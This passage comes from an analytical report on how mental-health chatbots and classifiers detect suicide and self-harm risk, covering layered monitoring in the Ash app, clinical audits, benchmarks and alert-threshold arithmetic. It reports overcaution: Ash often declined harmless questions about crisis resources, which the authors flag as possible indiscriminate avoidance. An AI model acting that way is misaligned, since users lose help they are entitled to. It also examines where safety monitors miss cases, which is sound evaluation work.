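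Swaminathan and colleagues examined 17 missed crises, which implies a sensitivity of 97 per cent. The filter discarded four of these messages because they used phrases that were not on its list, such as "tired of being alive". However, the paper's table of messages shows that the filter discarded 28 crises. If the table is right, the sensitivity was about 93 per cent.

The same detector did much worse on an earlier set of 481 messages from the seven days before recorded crises, flagging 88 per cent of its non-crisis messages. The October results looked better because ordinary traffic includes many messages that are easy to rule out, such as thanks for arranging an appointment. The detector was poor at distinguishing crisis messages from other messages sent by someone about to have a crisis.

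### Three layers

Unlike a list of phrases, a language model can take context into account. Ash uses language models in two layers that run during the conversation, and Stamatis and colleagues added a third that checks transcripts afterwards.

The first layer is the model that talks with the user. Slingshot AI trained it to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and respond with crisis resources, mainly 988, the American crisis line. It can use everything the user has said in the conversation.

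The second layer is a safety classifier, which monitors the user's messages without access to the talking model's replies. A fast model converts the text into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might be relevant. A slower language model then checks the flagged text and removes false alarms. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the talking model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

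In the third layer, another language model evaluates whole transcripts later. This is too late to help during the conversation, but it can reveal failures that nobody would otherwise notice.

Running a safety classifier separately from the talking model is useful because the two make different mistakes. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of suicidal danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they no longer mentioned either subject explicitly. The talking model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. Conversely, if a user mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago, the classifier can display the banner as a precaution while the talking model reasonably continues the conversation.

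If one layer missed 20 per cent of cases, another missed 5 per cent and their errors were unrelated, only 1 per cent of cases would get past both. In practice, both layers probably miss many of the same vague hints, so the share would be higher.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Stamatis and colleagues tested these layers on real conversations. They drew 10,000 from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

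The judge read each conversation four times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. In September, one flag was enough to send a conversation to the next step. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so in December the researchers required flags in at least three of the four readings. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the safety classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

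| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| The safety classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed suicidal or self-harm content | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| The talking model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| The user saw no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

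The three failures all concerned self-harm rather than suicide. One conversation ended with an ambiguous abbreviation from the user. In another, the talking model got the user to promise to contact someone but gave a crisis line only two conversations later. In the third, it calmed the user's urge to self-harm without mentioning resources, which the user had received a week earlier and received again three days later. The judge had flagged each conversation in at least three readings, so December's stricter rule would have flagged them too.

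This is good evidence for having more than one layer, since the talking model covered 96 per cent of the classifier's known misses. The failure rate that Stamatis and colleagues emphasise, 3 in 800 or 0.38 per cent, is less informative because the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no suicidal or self-harm content to miss. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the failure rate was almost 4 per cent.

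The classifier alone looks considerably weaker. Clinicians did not check the 456 conversations it flagged, so its sensitivity is unknown. Even if all 456 were genuine, it would have caught only 85 per cent of the 536 cases. The random sample suggests a lower figure. If 1 per cent of the 20,000 conversations contained suicidal or self-harm content, the classifier missed at least 80 of about 200 cases. The sample was small, so the true number of cases could plausibly be from 75 to 430, but even with 430 the classifier would have missed almost a fifth.

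### What six cases can show

In the main audit, clinicians reviewed only what the judge had flagged, so they could not find cases that both the judge and the classifier had missed. To check for such misses, clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what the software had decided. They found 6 cases, all of which the judge had flagged. The judge also raised 5 false alarms among the other 594 conversations. The talking model had given crisis resources in all 6 cases.

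The sensitivity of 100 per cent comes from only six cases, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 54 to 100 per cent. A judge with a true sensitivity of 54 per cent would catch all six about once in 40 attempts (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025), and one with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent would do so about once in four.

Stamatis and colleagues also used the rule of three, which gives an upper limit for the rate of an event that has not occurred in a sample. If a failure happens in a share p of all conversations, the chance of seeing none in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

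(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5 per cent.

This limit applies to all conversations, including the 99 per cent in which there was nothing to detect. If 1 conversation in 100 contains suicidal or self-harm content, a system that failed in half of those conversations would have an overall failure rate of 0.5 per cent. The failure rate when someone does express such thoughts is more useful, but only six conversations provide evidence about it. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few conversations, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 39 per cent.

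To show that the system fails in less than 5 per cent of conversations involving a suicidal crisis, researchers would need about 60 such conversations without a single failure. If 1 in 100 conversations involves a crisis, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find those 60. This is a lot of work, but possible for a company with many users.

The audit also counted it as a success if the user saw crisis resources, even if no clinician learned about the danger. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), who work for Crisis Text Line, argue in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that giving a suicidal young person a phone number is not enough. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None of the interviewees reported calling a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

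The audit also did not separate acute danger from passing thoughts, or suicidal thoughts from self-harm. A system that alerted a clinician to every confirmed case would therefore include people in no immediate danger, and the published figures do not show how many. The judge was built to find relevant content for clinicians to review, and it seems to do this well, but nobody has tested whether it can identify the people who need an urgent call.

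### Active or passive, past or ongoing

Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) tested some of these finer distinctions in *CRADLE BENCH*. They collected posts from Reddit forums about suicide, self-harm, abuse and general distress, and mental health professionals labelled 600 of them for the test. The professionals labelled suicidal ideation as active if the person mentioned a plan, preparation or clear intent, and as passive if the person only wished to be dead. They also labelled each crisis as ongoing or past, because someone who describes suicidal thoughts from ten years ago may need support but not an emergency response.

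The table shows the sensitivity of three leading models of 2025 for each label.

| Label | Posts | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, ongoing | 54 | 91% | 96% | 94% |
| Passive, ongoing | 77 | 84% | 92% | 95% |
| Active, past | 11 | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Passive, past | 4 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The models did well on ongoing ideation, and they detected crises better than these figures suggest, because a model that mislabels passive ideation as active would still raise an alert. Across all kinds of crisis, including abuse, GPT-5 labelled only about 11 of the 414 crisis posts as "no crisis". It also labelled 23 of the 186 non-crisis posts as crises. There are too few posts about past ideation to judge how well the models recognise it.

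Byun and colleagues found that models often confused active and passive ideation. In one post, a homeless 18-year-old wrote about dying but was unsure about going through with it. The experts labelled this passive because there was no plan or method, while GPT-5 labelled it active. In another post, someone with a long history of medication problems briefly mentioned that they had been afraid of harming themselves. Two models reported past self-harm, but the experts saw no crisis.

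Small models did much worse, which matters because a safety classifier must be fast and cheap enough to check every message. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 per cent of the posts with active, ongoing ideation but recognised only 59 per cent of the harmless posts as harmless.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's content filter blocked 14 of the 600 posts as prohibited material, and the scores in the table leave those posts out. In a live system, such a filter could stop the detector from assessing the messages it is meant to find, so developers would have to treat a blocked message as a possible alert.

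The scores may also be slightly too high because of how the labels were corrected. A psychologist rechecked 131 posts whose original labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models, and could change those labels. Nobody systematically rechecked the posts on which people and models agreed, so the corrections could only bring the labels closer to the models' answers. The posts are also single, complete accounts written for strangers, but in a conversation the same information may come out over several messages.

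### Noticing risk without asking about it

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk over a whole conversation. One language model plays a distressed user, the chatbot replies, and a second language model judges the chatbot's behaviour. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked the second model's judgements against those of clinicians. The researchers all work for Spring Health, which developed the test, and hold equity in its parent or affiliate, Spring Care.

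The researchers generated 90 conversations between simulated users and three chatbots, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

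This does not make the judge better than a clinician, because a majority view is more stable than one person's rating and so easier to agree with. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, agreement was 0.76, about the same as among the clinicians alone. The judge was also weaker on the most serious failures. It detected between 77 and 85 per cent of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the language model used.

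The clinicians' ratings of the chatbots matter more for alerts. Clinicians found that the chatbot had failed to recognise signs of risk in only 4 of 270 ratings (1.5 per cent). But in 144 (53 per cent), they found that it had failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Clinicians need this information to decide how quickly to act on an alert. If the chatbot never asks, even a perfect classifier cannot find the answer in the transcript. Part of the solution is therefore to improve the conversation rather than the detector.

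These figures come from simulated users with only ten profiles. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. The users were also meant to differ in how openly they disclosed their thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level only 37 per cent of the time. The test may therefore include too few guarded users, whose risk is hardest to recognise.

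Experts agree much more on some judgements than on others. In one round of labelling for CRADLE Bench, two experts agreed almost perfectly on ongoing suicidal ideation. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), four experts sorted 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or none, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.55 on a similar scale. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, reports that clinicians' safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. A live detector has to decide after each message whether to raise an alert. If experts cannot agree on when a conversation becomes dangerous, it is hard to judge whether the detector reacted in time.

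### Between the extremes of risk

Recent reviews conclude that chatbots handle obvious cases well but intermediate ones poorly. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies and considered one by McBain and colleagues the most rigorous on this point. McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated the risk of answering each question. The chatbots refused the most dangerous questions, and two of the three always answered the safest ones, such as requests for statistics. But they did not meaningfully distinguish between questions of low, medium and high risk.

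Stamatis and colleagues repeated this test with newer models. For questions in the high category, just below the most dangerous, the share of direct answers ranged from 0 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 79 per cent for GPT-5.1. Ash never answered these questions directly, but it also often avoided harmless ones. When asked about good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it gave a direct answer in 25 of 100 attempts, while the other models did so in at least 74. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could be indiscriminate avoidance. A system that treats every mention of suicide as dangerous will miss few crises, but its reactions are little help in identifying who is in danger.

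The test also measures whether a chatbot answers a risky question, not how well it judges the danger a person is in. Studies of the second task are less reassuring about the extremes. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a study in which chatbots assessed fictional veterans. The chatbots rated the most acute cases lower than mental health professionals did and the least acute cases higher, much like the severity detectors whose estimates drift towards the middle. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. The claim that chatbots do well at the extremes therefore seems better supported for refusing dangerous requests than for assessing people.

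Researchers agree more broadly that indirect disclosure is hard to recognise. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots now respond much better to explicit statements than earlier versions did, but often miss warning signs that are ambiguous or spread over several messages. In one study they cite, chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect prompts at least 20 per cent of the time. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same weakness in all five models they tested on 2,046 messages. Young people often disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and gradually, so average results may overstate how well a detector would work for them.

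The reviews also show that results depend heavily on the standard used to judge a response. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a study in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Zuromski and colleagues report that most of the chatbots in the same study offered emergency resources, but often gave inaccurate information about those resources. Many of these responses might have met the standard of the Ash audit, which counted whether the user saw crisis resources.

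Most of the studies in both reviews used older models and prompts written by researchers, so they may underestimate how well current systems recognise a suicidal crisis. They may also overestimate it, because a researcher who writes a suicidal message usually makes sure it contains something to detect. Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on live detection in the general chatbots and companion apps that the public uses. The companies that run these products have the conversations needed for an audit like the one done on Ash, with a much larger random sample.

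## Setting the alert threshold: false alarms against misses

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the software alerts a clinician. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common the condition is among the people monitored and how much harm each kind of error does.

### How the base rate changes the value of an alert

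Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is correct:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all monitored people who have the condition and set off an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share who set off an alert without having the condition.

At the PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, the model that Tieleman and colleagues trained for Ash has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.64. About 80 per cent of its test users were depressed, so it would flag 73.6 per cent of users correctly and 7.2 per cent wrongly, making 91 per cent of alerts correct. If only 10 per cent of users were depressed, it would flag 9.2 per cent correctly and 32.4 per cent wrongly, and about 22 per cent of alerts would be correct.

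Kintsugi's voice tool has a sensitivity of 71 per cent and a specificity of 74 per cent, according to *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed, it would correctly flag 71 of the 100 and miss 29. It would also raise false alarms about 234 of the other 900, so 23 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

| Base rate | Correct alerts, Ash model | Correct alerts, voice tool |
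|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 92% |
| 50% | 72% | 73% |
| 20% | 39% | 41% |
| 10% | 22% | 23% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The two columns are almost the same, although the Ash model misses far fewer people and the voice tool raises fewer false alarms. This is because the detectors have similar likelihood ratios (sensitivity divided by 1 − specificity), 2.6 for the Ash model and 2.7 for the voice tool. An alert multiplies the odds that someone has the condition by the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 10 per cent the odds are 1 to 9, and an alert from the Ash model raises them to 2.6 to 9, a probability of 22 per cent.

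The language model that judged transcripts in the Ash safety audit had a likelihood ratio of about 119, though the estimate rests on only six true cases. With a ratio that high, 6 of its 11 flags in the random sample were correct even though only 1 conversation in 100 contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. But predicting what people will do is much harder than recognising what they have written, which is all the judge had to do. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, and found pooled likelihood ratios of 6.5 to 9.9. In the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, when the base rate of suicide is 2 per cent, even an algorithm with a ratio of 10 would be correct in only 17 per cent of its alerts for suicide. In the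 general population, only 0.1 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes, which may be wrong. Where few people are depressed, most non-cases have hardly any symptoms and could be easier to rule out. The Ash model's specificity would probably rise only slightly, since it tends to overestimate severity in people with minimal symptoms. Specificity can also be much lower in a new group, as it was when Cerebral tried its crisis detector on messages from the week before a crisis.

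### How false alarms add up

An agent can check the same person in every conversation, so false alarms accumulate even at a low error rate. In the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged 5 of 594 harmless conversations, or 0.84 per cent. The judge checked transcripts after the conversations, but a live detector could make errors at the same rate.

Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, report how often people use Ash. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI. A random sample of 1,000 users who were still active in their fourth week averaged about 28 conversations in 28 days. If every conversation is harmless and each has the same independent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in that time is:

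1 − (1 − 0.0084)²⁸ ≈ 0.21

About 21 per cent of users with 28 conversations a month, the average, would get at least one false alarm in that month. A few heavy users raise the average. The median user has 18 conversations and a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm. These estimates are uncertain because the judge's error rate is based on only five false alarms. Across the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judge's specificity, the chance for someone with 28 conversations ranges from about 8 to 42 per cent.

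The errors are unlikely to be independent, because their causes often persist. Someone who makes dark jokes, writes crime fiction or is grieving for a relative who died by suicide may set off the detector repeatedly, while other users never do. If all the false alarms came from a tenth of users, only about 9 per cent of all users would get one in a month, but that tenth would average more than two each. With 100,000 users at this level of activity, reviewers would still face more than 23,000 false alarms a month.

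Misses can cluster in the same way. A detector that misses 20 per cent of suicidal conversations would miss three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. But if a person only ever hints at suicidal thoughts, the detector may miss them every time.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose that a detector gives the probability, p, that a person has the condition. If the software raises an alert, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p. If it stays silent, the chance of a miss is p. Alerting therefore has the lower expected cost when:

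p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the alert threshold:

p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent, and if it is a little more than twice as bad, the threshold is about 30 per cent.

The harm attributed to a miss should include only what an alert would have prevented. If a clinician's phone call prevents one suicide attempt in ten, then missing someone who goes on to make an attempt counts as a tenth of the harm of that attempt. An alert sent to an inbox nobody reads prevents nothing, so no threshold would make it worthwhile, however severe the outcome.

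The formula also needs a calibrated probability. A detector is calibrated if, among people it rates at 10 per cent, about 10 in 100 have the condition. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration. The Ash model estimates a PHQ-9 total, not a probability, so a developer would have to work out how likely depression is at each estimated total. That probability would change with the base rate. Evidence that makes depression 90 per cent likely in a group where 80 per cent are depressed makes it only 20 per cent likely in a group where 10 per cent are.

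A trial of alerts in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows how far wrong the probabilities can be (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*). Software used health records to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days, and alerted the clinician if the risk was 2 per cent or more. It flagged 8 per cent of visits, and the average estimate for the flagged patients was over 3 per cent. If the estimates had been accurate, about 19 of the 561 flagged patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days.

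The researchers found no recorded attempts or suicidal thoughts. By the rule of three, this puts the upper limit on the rate of recorded attempts at about 0.5 per cent. Hospital records miss some attempts, and the alerts may have prevented a few, but the estimates were very probably much too high for these clinics. A clinician who thought the alerts marked a risk of at least 2 per cent would have been misled.

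### Net benefit

Net benefit is a way of judging whether a detector's alerts do more good than harm at a given threshold. The formula, which *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* applies to liver cancer, is:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of people and t the threshold probability. The last factor is the weight of one false alarm relative to one correct alert. At a threshold of 5 per cent it is 1 ÷ 19, so 19 false alarms offset one correct alert.

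For the 1,000 people the voice tool assessed, the net benefit at a 5 per cent threshold is 0.071 − 0.234 × 0.0526, or 0.059. This is equivalent to 59 correct alerts with no false alarms. Alerting on everyone would give 100 correct alerts and 900 false alarms, a net benefit of 0.053. Alerting on nobody gives a net benefit of 0 at any threshold.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Voice tool | Alert on everyone |
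|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.045 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.013 | −0.125 |
| 2.3 | 30% | −0.029 | −0.286 |

At a threshold probability of 5 per cent, the tool's advantage over alerting on everyone is equivalent to only six correct alerts per 1,000 people. At 30 per cent its net benefit is negative, so a clinic would do better to ignore it or require a higher score for an alert. With its current cut-off, the tool is useful if a miss is between about 3 and 23 times as bad as a false alarm.

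Even this overstates the net benefit, because it leaves out the uncertain results. If those results raise no alert, sensitivity is an estimated 57 per cent and specificity an estimated 79 per cent. Net benefit at the 5 per cent threshold then falls to 0.047, which is worse than alerting on everyone.

The Ash model does poorly on the same test. Tieleman and colleagues report that only 67 per cent of the users it left unflagged at the cut-off of 10 were free of depression. Because depression was so common among the test users, the model beats alerting on everyone only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false alarm. Tieleman and colleagues also note that people generally consider a miss more harmful than a false alarm. If they consider it more than twice as harmful, the company would do better to offer every user a proper assessment.

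The threshold can also change which of two detectors has the higher net benefit. Tieleman and colleagues compare their Ash model with a diary model that had a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.95 when Shin and colleagues tested it on entries from 91 app users. In a population where 10 per cent are depressed, the Ash model has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5 per cent (0.075 against 0.060), but the diary model is clearly better at 30 per cent (0.043 against −0.047). The Ash model is better only if a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

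Net benefit is normally highest at low thresholds, because false alarms carry little weight there. Researchers sometimes misread this pattern. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* reports that its detector had the highest net benefit at low thresholds, and suggests that it may therefore be especially valuable for finding people early. The better measure is the detector's advantage over alerting on everyone, which for the voice tool is much smaller at a threshold of 5 per cent than at 10.

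### Who decides what an error costs

Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that there is often no single best threshold for a prediction model, because clinicians and patients weigh the errors differently. For example, a clinician might require a higher predicted risk before referring a patient who has strong support from family and friends. Software with a built-in threshold applies one weighting of the errors to everyone, and users usually cannot see who chose it.

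Some developers use a statistical rule to set the threshold. *Development and temporal validation of a screening-based prediction model for suicidal ideation* uses the Youden index, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, to set a cut-off of about 13 per cent for students arriving at university counselling services. That cut-off implies that a miss is nearly seven times as bad as a false alarm, but nobody had to decide whether this ratio was right. If a model is well calibrated, the Youden cut-off falls at the base rate.

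The argument for a low threshold is that a miss may be fatal, while a false alarm may require only a phone call. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* describes a trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder in which 11 participants' answers to weekly surveys triggered 12 risk alerts. Clinicians telephoned the participants and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk of attempting suicide in the near future, so for those people the alerts were false alarms as warnings of immediate danger. But most of the alerts had picked up real thoughts of death or suicide, and the participants made or reviewed a safety plan with a clinician.

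This argument is weaker when the response is more intrusive. A visit from the police or a stay in hospital can do serious harm to someone who was never in danger. False alarms also take up staff time, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may pay less attention to the next alert. Seyedsalehi and Fazel mention this "alarm fatigue" as a risk when the outcome is rare.

False alarms could also deter people from talking openly. Someone who gets an unwanted call after a dark joke may say less next time, leaving the detector with less evidence. A lower threshold could therefore cause more misses than it prevents. This is plausible, but the accuracy studies could not measure it because the people in the conversations and recordings they used had no reason to expect an alert.

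The patient suffers most from either error, but the threshold is usually set by the company or clinic, which pays reviewers for every false alarm and may be sued over a miss. Asking patients in advance which responses they would accept, and at what level of risk, would bring the harm to patients into the decision, at least for non-emergency responses.

### How accurate suicide prediction must be

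Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, estimated these costs for the United States. They modelled two interventions for patients whom an algorithm had flagged as high-risk: a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, at $96 a patient, and cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088. Drawing on earlier trials, they assumed that the plan and calls would reduce suicide attempts by 17 per cent for a year and therapy by 53 per cent. They considered a programme worthwhile if it cost the health system at most $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

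| Response to an alert | Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | Alerts that must be correct (attempt within a year) | False alarms per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and phone calls | 17% | 0.8% | about 125 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 36% | 1.7% | about 60 |

These requirements are surprisingly low. Ross and colleagues point out that suicide does enormous harm and that American guidelines recommend drugs to prevent strokes at similar levels of annual risk. At 95 per cent specificity, three existing algorithms had sensitivities of 26, 33 and 48 per cent, so all three were accurate enough for the phone calls and one was accurate enough for therapy.

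The results depend on the assumptions. If the health system would pay only $50,000 for a year of full health, the calls would be worth their cost only if the software had a sensitivity of at least 57 per cent. If the calls worked half as well, twice as many alerts would have to be correct. That is a real concern because most of the evidence for these treatments comes from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Nobody had shown that the treatments work for people identified by software, so Ross and colleagues recommended pilot studies rather than wide use.

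Spittal and colleagues concluded the opposite, that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. In most of the studies they pooled, the algorithms rated as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. They object that most people who need help would not get it at the sensitivities Ross and colleagues accept.

That objection is strongest where a service could offer help to everyone. About 16 per cent of people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm return within a year after harming themselves again. Among those whom a typical algorithm rates as low-risk, the figure is about 10 per cent, still far above the 1.7 per cent at which therapy becomes worthwhile in the American model. Self-harm and attempted suicide are not quite the same outcome, but the gap is large. The algorithm would not change the decision,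 so Spittal and colleagues are right to recommend assessment and aftercare for all these patients. In primary care, very few patients will attempt suicide in a given year, and nobody can offer therapy to everyone. An algorithm that finds a third of those at risk could be better than nothing there, if the treatment works.

A British model shows that the benefit can come from reducing false alarms. Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, studied a tool that classes patients as high risk if their chance of suicide within a year is above 1 per cent. Fazel, a co-author, helped develop the tool. The model estimated that it would save £599 per patient and slightly improve quality of life.

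Botchway and colleagues assumed that clinicians without the tool would give extra treatment to half of their patients, while the tool would select only a quarter. They also assumed that this treatment prevents a tenth of suicides but slightly reduces quality of life through the side effects of medication. Nearly all of the gain in quality of life comes from sparing people unnecessary treatment rather than from preventing deaths. If clinicians actually give extra treatment to far fewer than half of their patients, much of the saving disappears.

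All these models predict behaviour from records or questionnaires, whereas an agent can pick up what someone has just said. Half of the alerts from a detector like the Ash judge might be false. If 5 per cent of the people it flagged correctly attempted suicide within a year, nearly 3 per cent of all its alerts would be followed by an attempt, which would meet both of the American requirements. The 5 per cent is an assumption.

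### Alternatives to a single cut-off

A single cut-off is easy to explain and test, but it can trigger an alert for one person and not for another whose score is almost the same. If the detector is off by four points on average, many people will fall on the wrong side of the cut-off by chance.

Graded tiers match the response to the probability. At a low probability the agent could ask another question, at a higher one it could leave a note for the patient's next appointment, and at the highest it could request an urgent call. Under the cost formula, a gentler response justifies a lower threshold because a false alarm is less of a burden. Ross and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with a lower requirement for phone calls than for therapy. The lowest tier will contain the most false alarms, so its response should impose almost no burden.

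An "uncertain" answer, like the one Kintsugi's tool gives, is useful only if someone follows it up. A follow-up question before any alert can remove many false alarms. Suppose that, among the 305 people the voice tool flagged, this question correctly identifies 85 per cent of those who are depressed and 85 per cent of those who are not.

| | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
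| Voice tool alone | 71 | 234 | 29 |
| Voice tool and follow-up question | 60 | 35 | 40 |

The follow-up raises the share of alerts that are correct from 23 to 63 per cent, but adds 11 misses. At a threshold of 5 per cent the net benefit hardly changes, but at 30 per cent it rises from −0.029 to 0.045. The follow-up is therefore most useful when it is important to avoid false alarms.

Relying on a follow-up question is riskier in a possible suicidal crisis, because people may deny suicidal thoughts when asked. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes the usual process in three American health systems. Patients who report frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9 of the PHQ-9 should receive a fuller assessment, but the process may end if they deny such thoughts or skip the form. The trial is testing whether to add a statistical risk model. Another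 option is to ask less directly. Physician's Weekly reports that researchers reduced false positives when they supplemented ordinary screening with items from the SCS, a questionnaire that does not ask directly about suicidal thoughts. A denial should not cancel an alert about an explicit plan, however the question is worded.

Staff capacity can also set the threshold. Stamatis and colleagues made their rule stricter when clinicians could not keep up with the flags. The new rule would have reduced the judge's flags on the September conversations from 576 to 258. None of the 318 dropped conversations was a confirmed failure to provide crisis resources, which is some evidence that the change was safe, but the upper limit on the failure rate in this group was still 0.94 per cent.

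A clinic can plan its work if it caps alerts at a fixed share of patients, such as the 5 per cent with the highest scores. But whether a patient gets help then depends partly on how ill the other patients are that week. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, the top 5 per cent accounted for 43 per cent of suicide attempts and 48 per cent of suicides over the next 90 days. Reviewing only that group uses limited time efficiently but misses more than half of the cases. A clinic that uses a cap should count the people it had no time to review as misses, because otherwise a staff shortage will make its patients appear to be at low risk.

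Setting a separate threshold for each group may correct for biased scores. Kintsugi's tool, for example, seems to give men lower scores. If 10 per cent of each sex were depressed, 29 per cent of its alerts about men would be correct, but only 21 per cent of those about women. The tool would in effect require stronger evidence of depression to raise an alert about a man than about a woman.

If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, using one threshold for everyone minimizes total harm, as long as each type of error is equally harmful in both groups. It can still miss a larger share of cases in the group where worsening is less common, because fewer of its members reach the threshold. A developer may then have to choose between keeping one threshold and missing the same share of cases in each group.

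### Finding the misses

A clinic that reviews only the alerts can't tell how many depressed people the detector misses. With the voice tool, staff would assess 305 people and find that 71 were depressed, and they would find the same if the detector had missed 290 people instead of 29. If they calculated sensitivity from only the cases they knew about, it would be 100 per cent.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the people who raised no alert. In this example there are 695 of them, including the 29 misses, so a sample of 100 would contain about four depressed people. Finding four would give an estimate of 28 misses in the whole group. This estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 69 misses, which would put the sensitivity anywhere between 51 and 90 per cent. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold can make the estimate more precise if most misses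 are there, as long as those people count for proportionally less in the calculation.

Stamatis and colleagues used their random sample of 600 conversations in this way, but they also made a more optimistic estimate by dividing the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity. This gave between 3 and about 5.5 failures in all 20,000 conversations. The calculation assumes that Ash's talking model was no more likely to fail in conversations the judge missed than in those it flagged, but both may miss the same vague hints. An estimate from the random sample alone does not need this assumption, and it allows for up to about 100 failures.

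A service that only reads random conversations will miss people who are getting worse but told the agent nothing. To find them, it has to ask a random sample of its users directly, with a questionnaire or an interview. Later events are also an unreliable check, because if a clinician acts on an alert and prevents a suicide attempt, the records will show an alert with no attempt, just as they would after a false alarm. Reviewers should therefore record what they found when they spoke to the person, before anyone knows the outcome.

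## Passing a case to a clinician, and what follows

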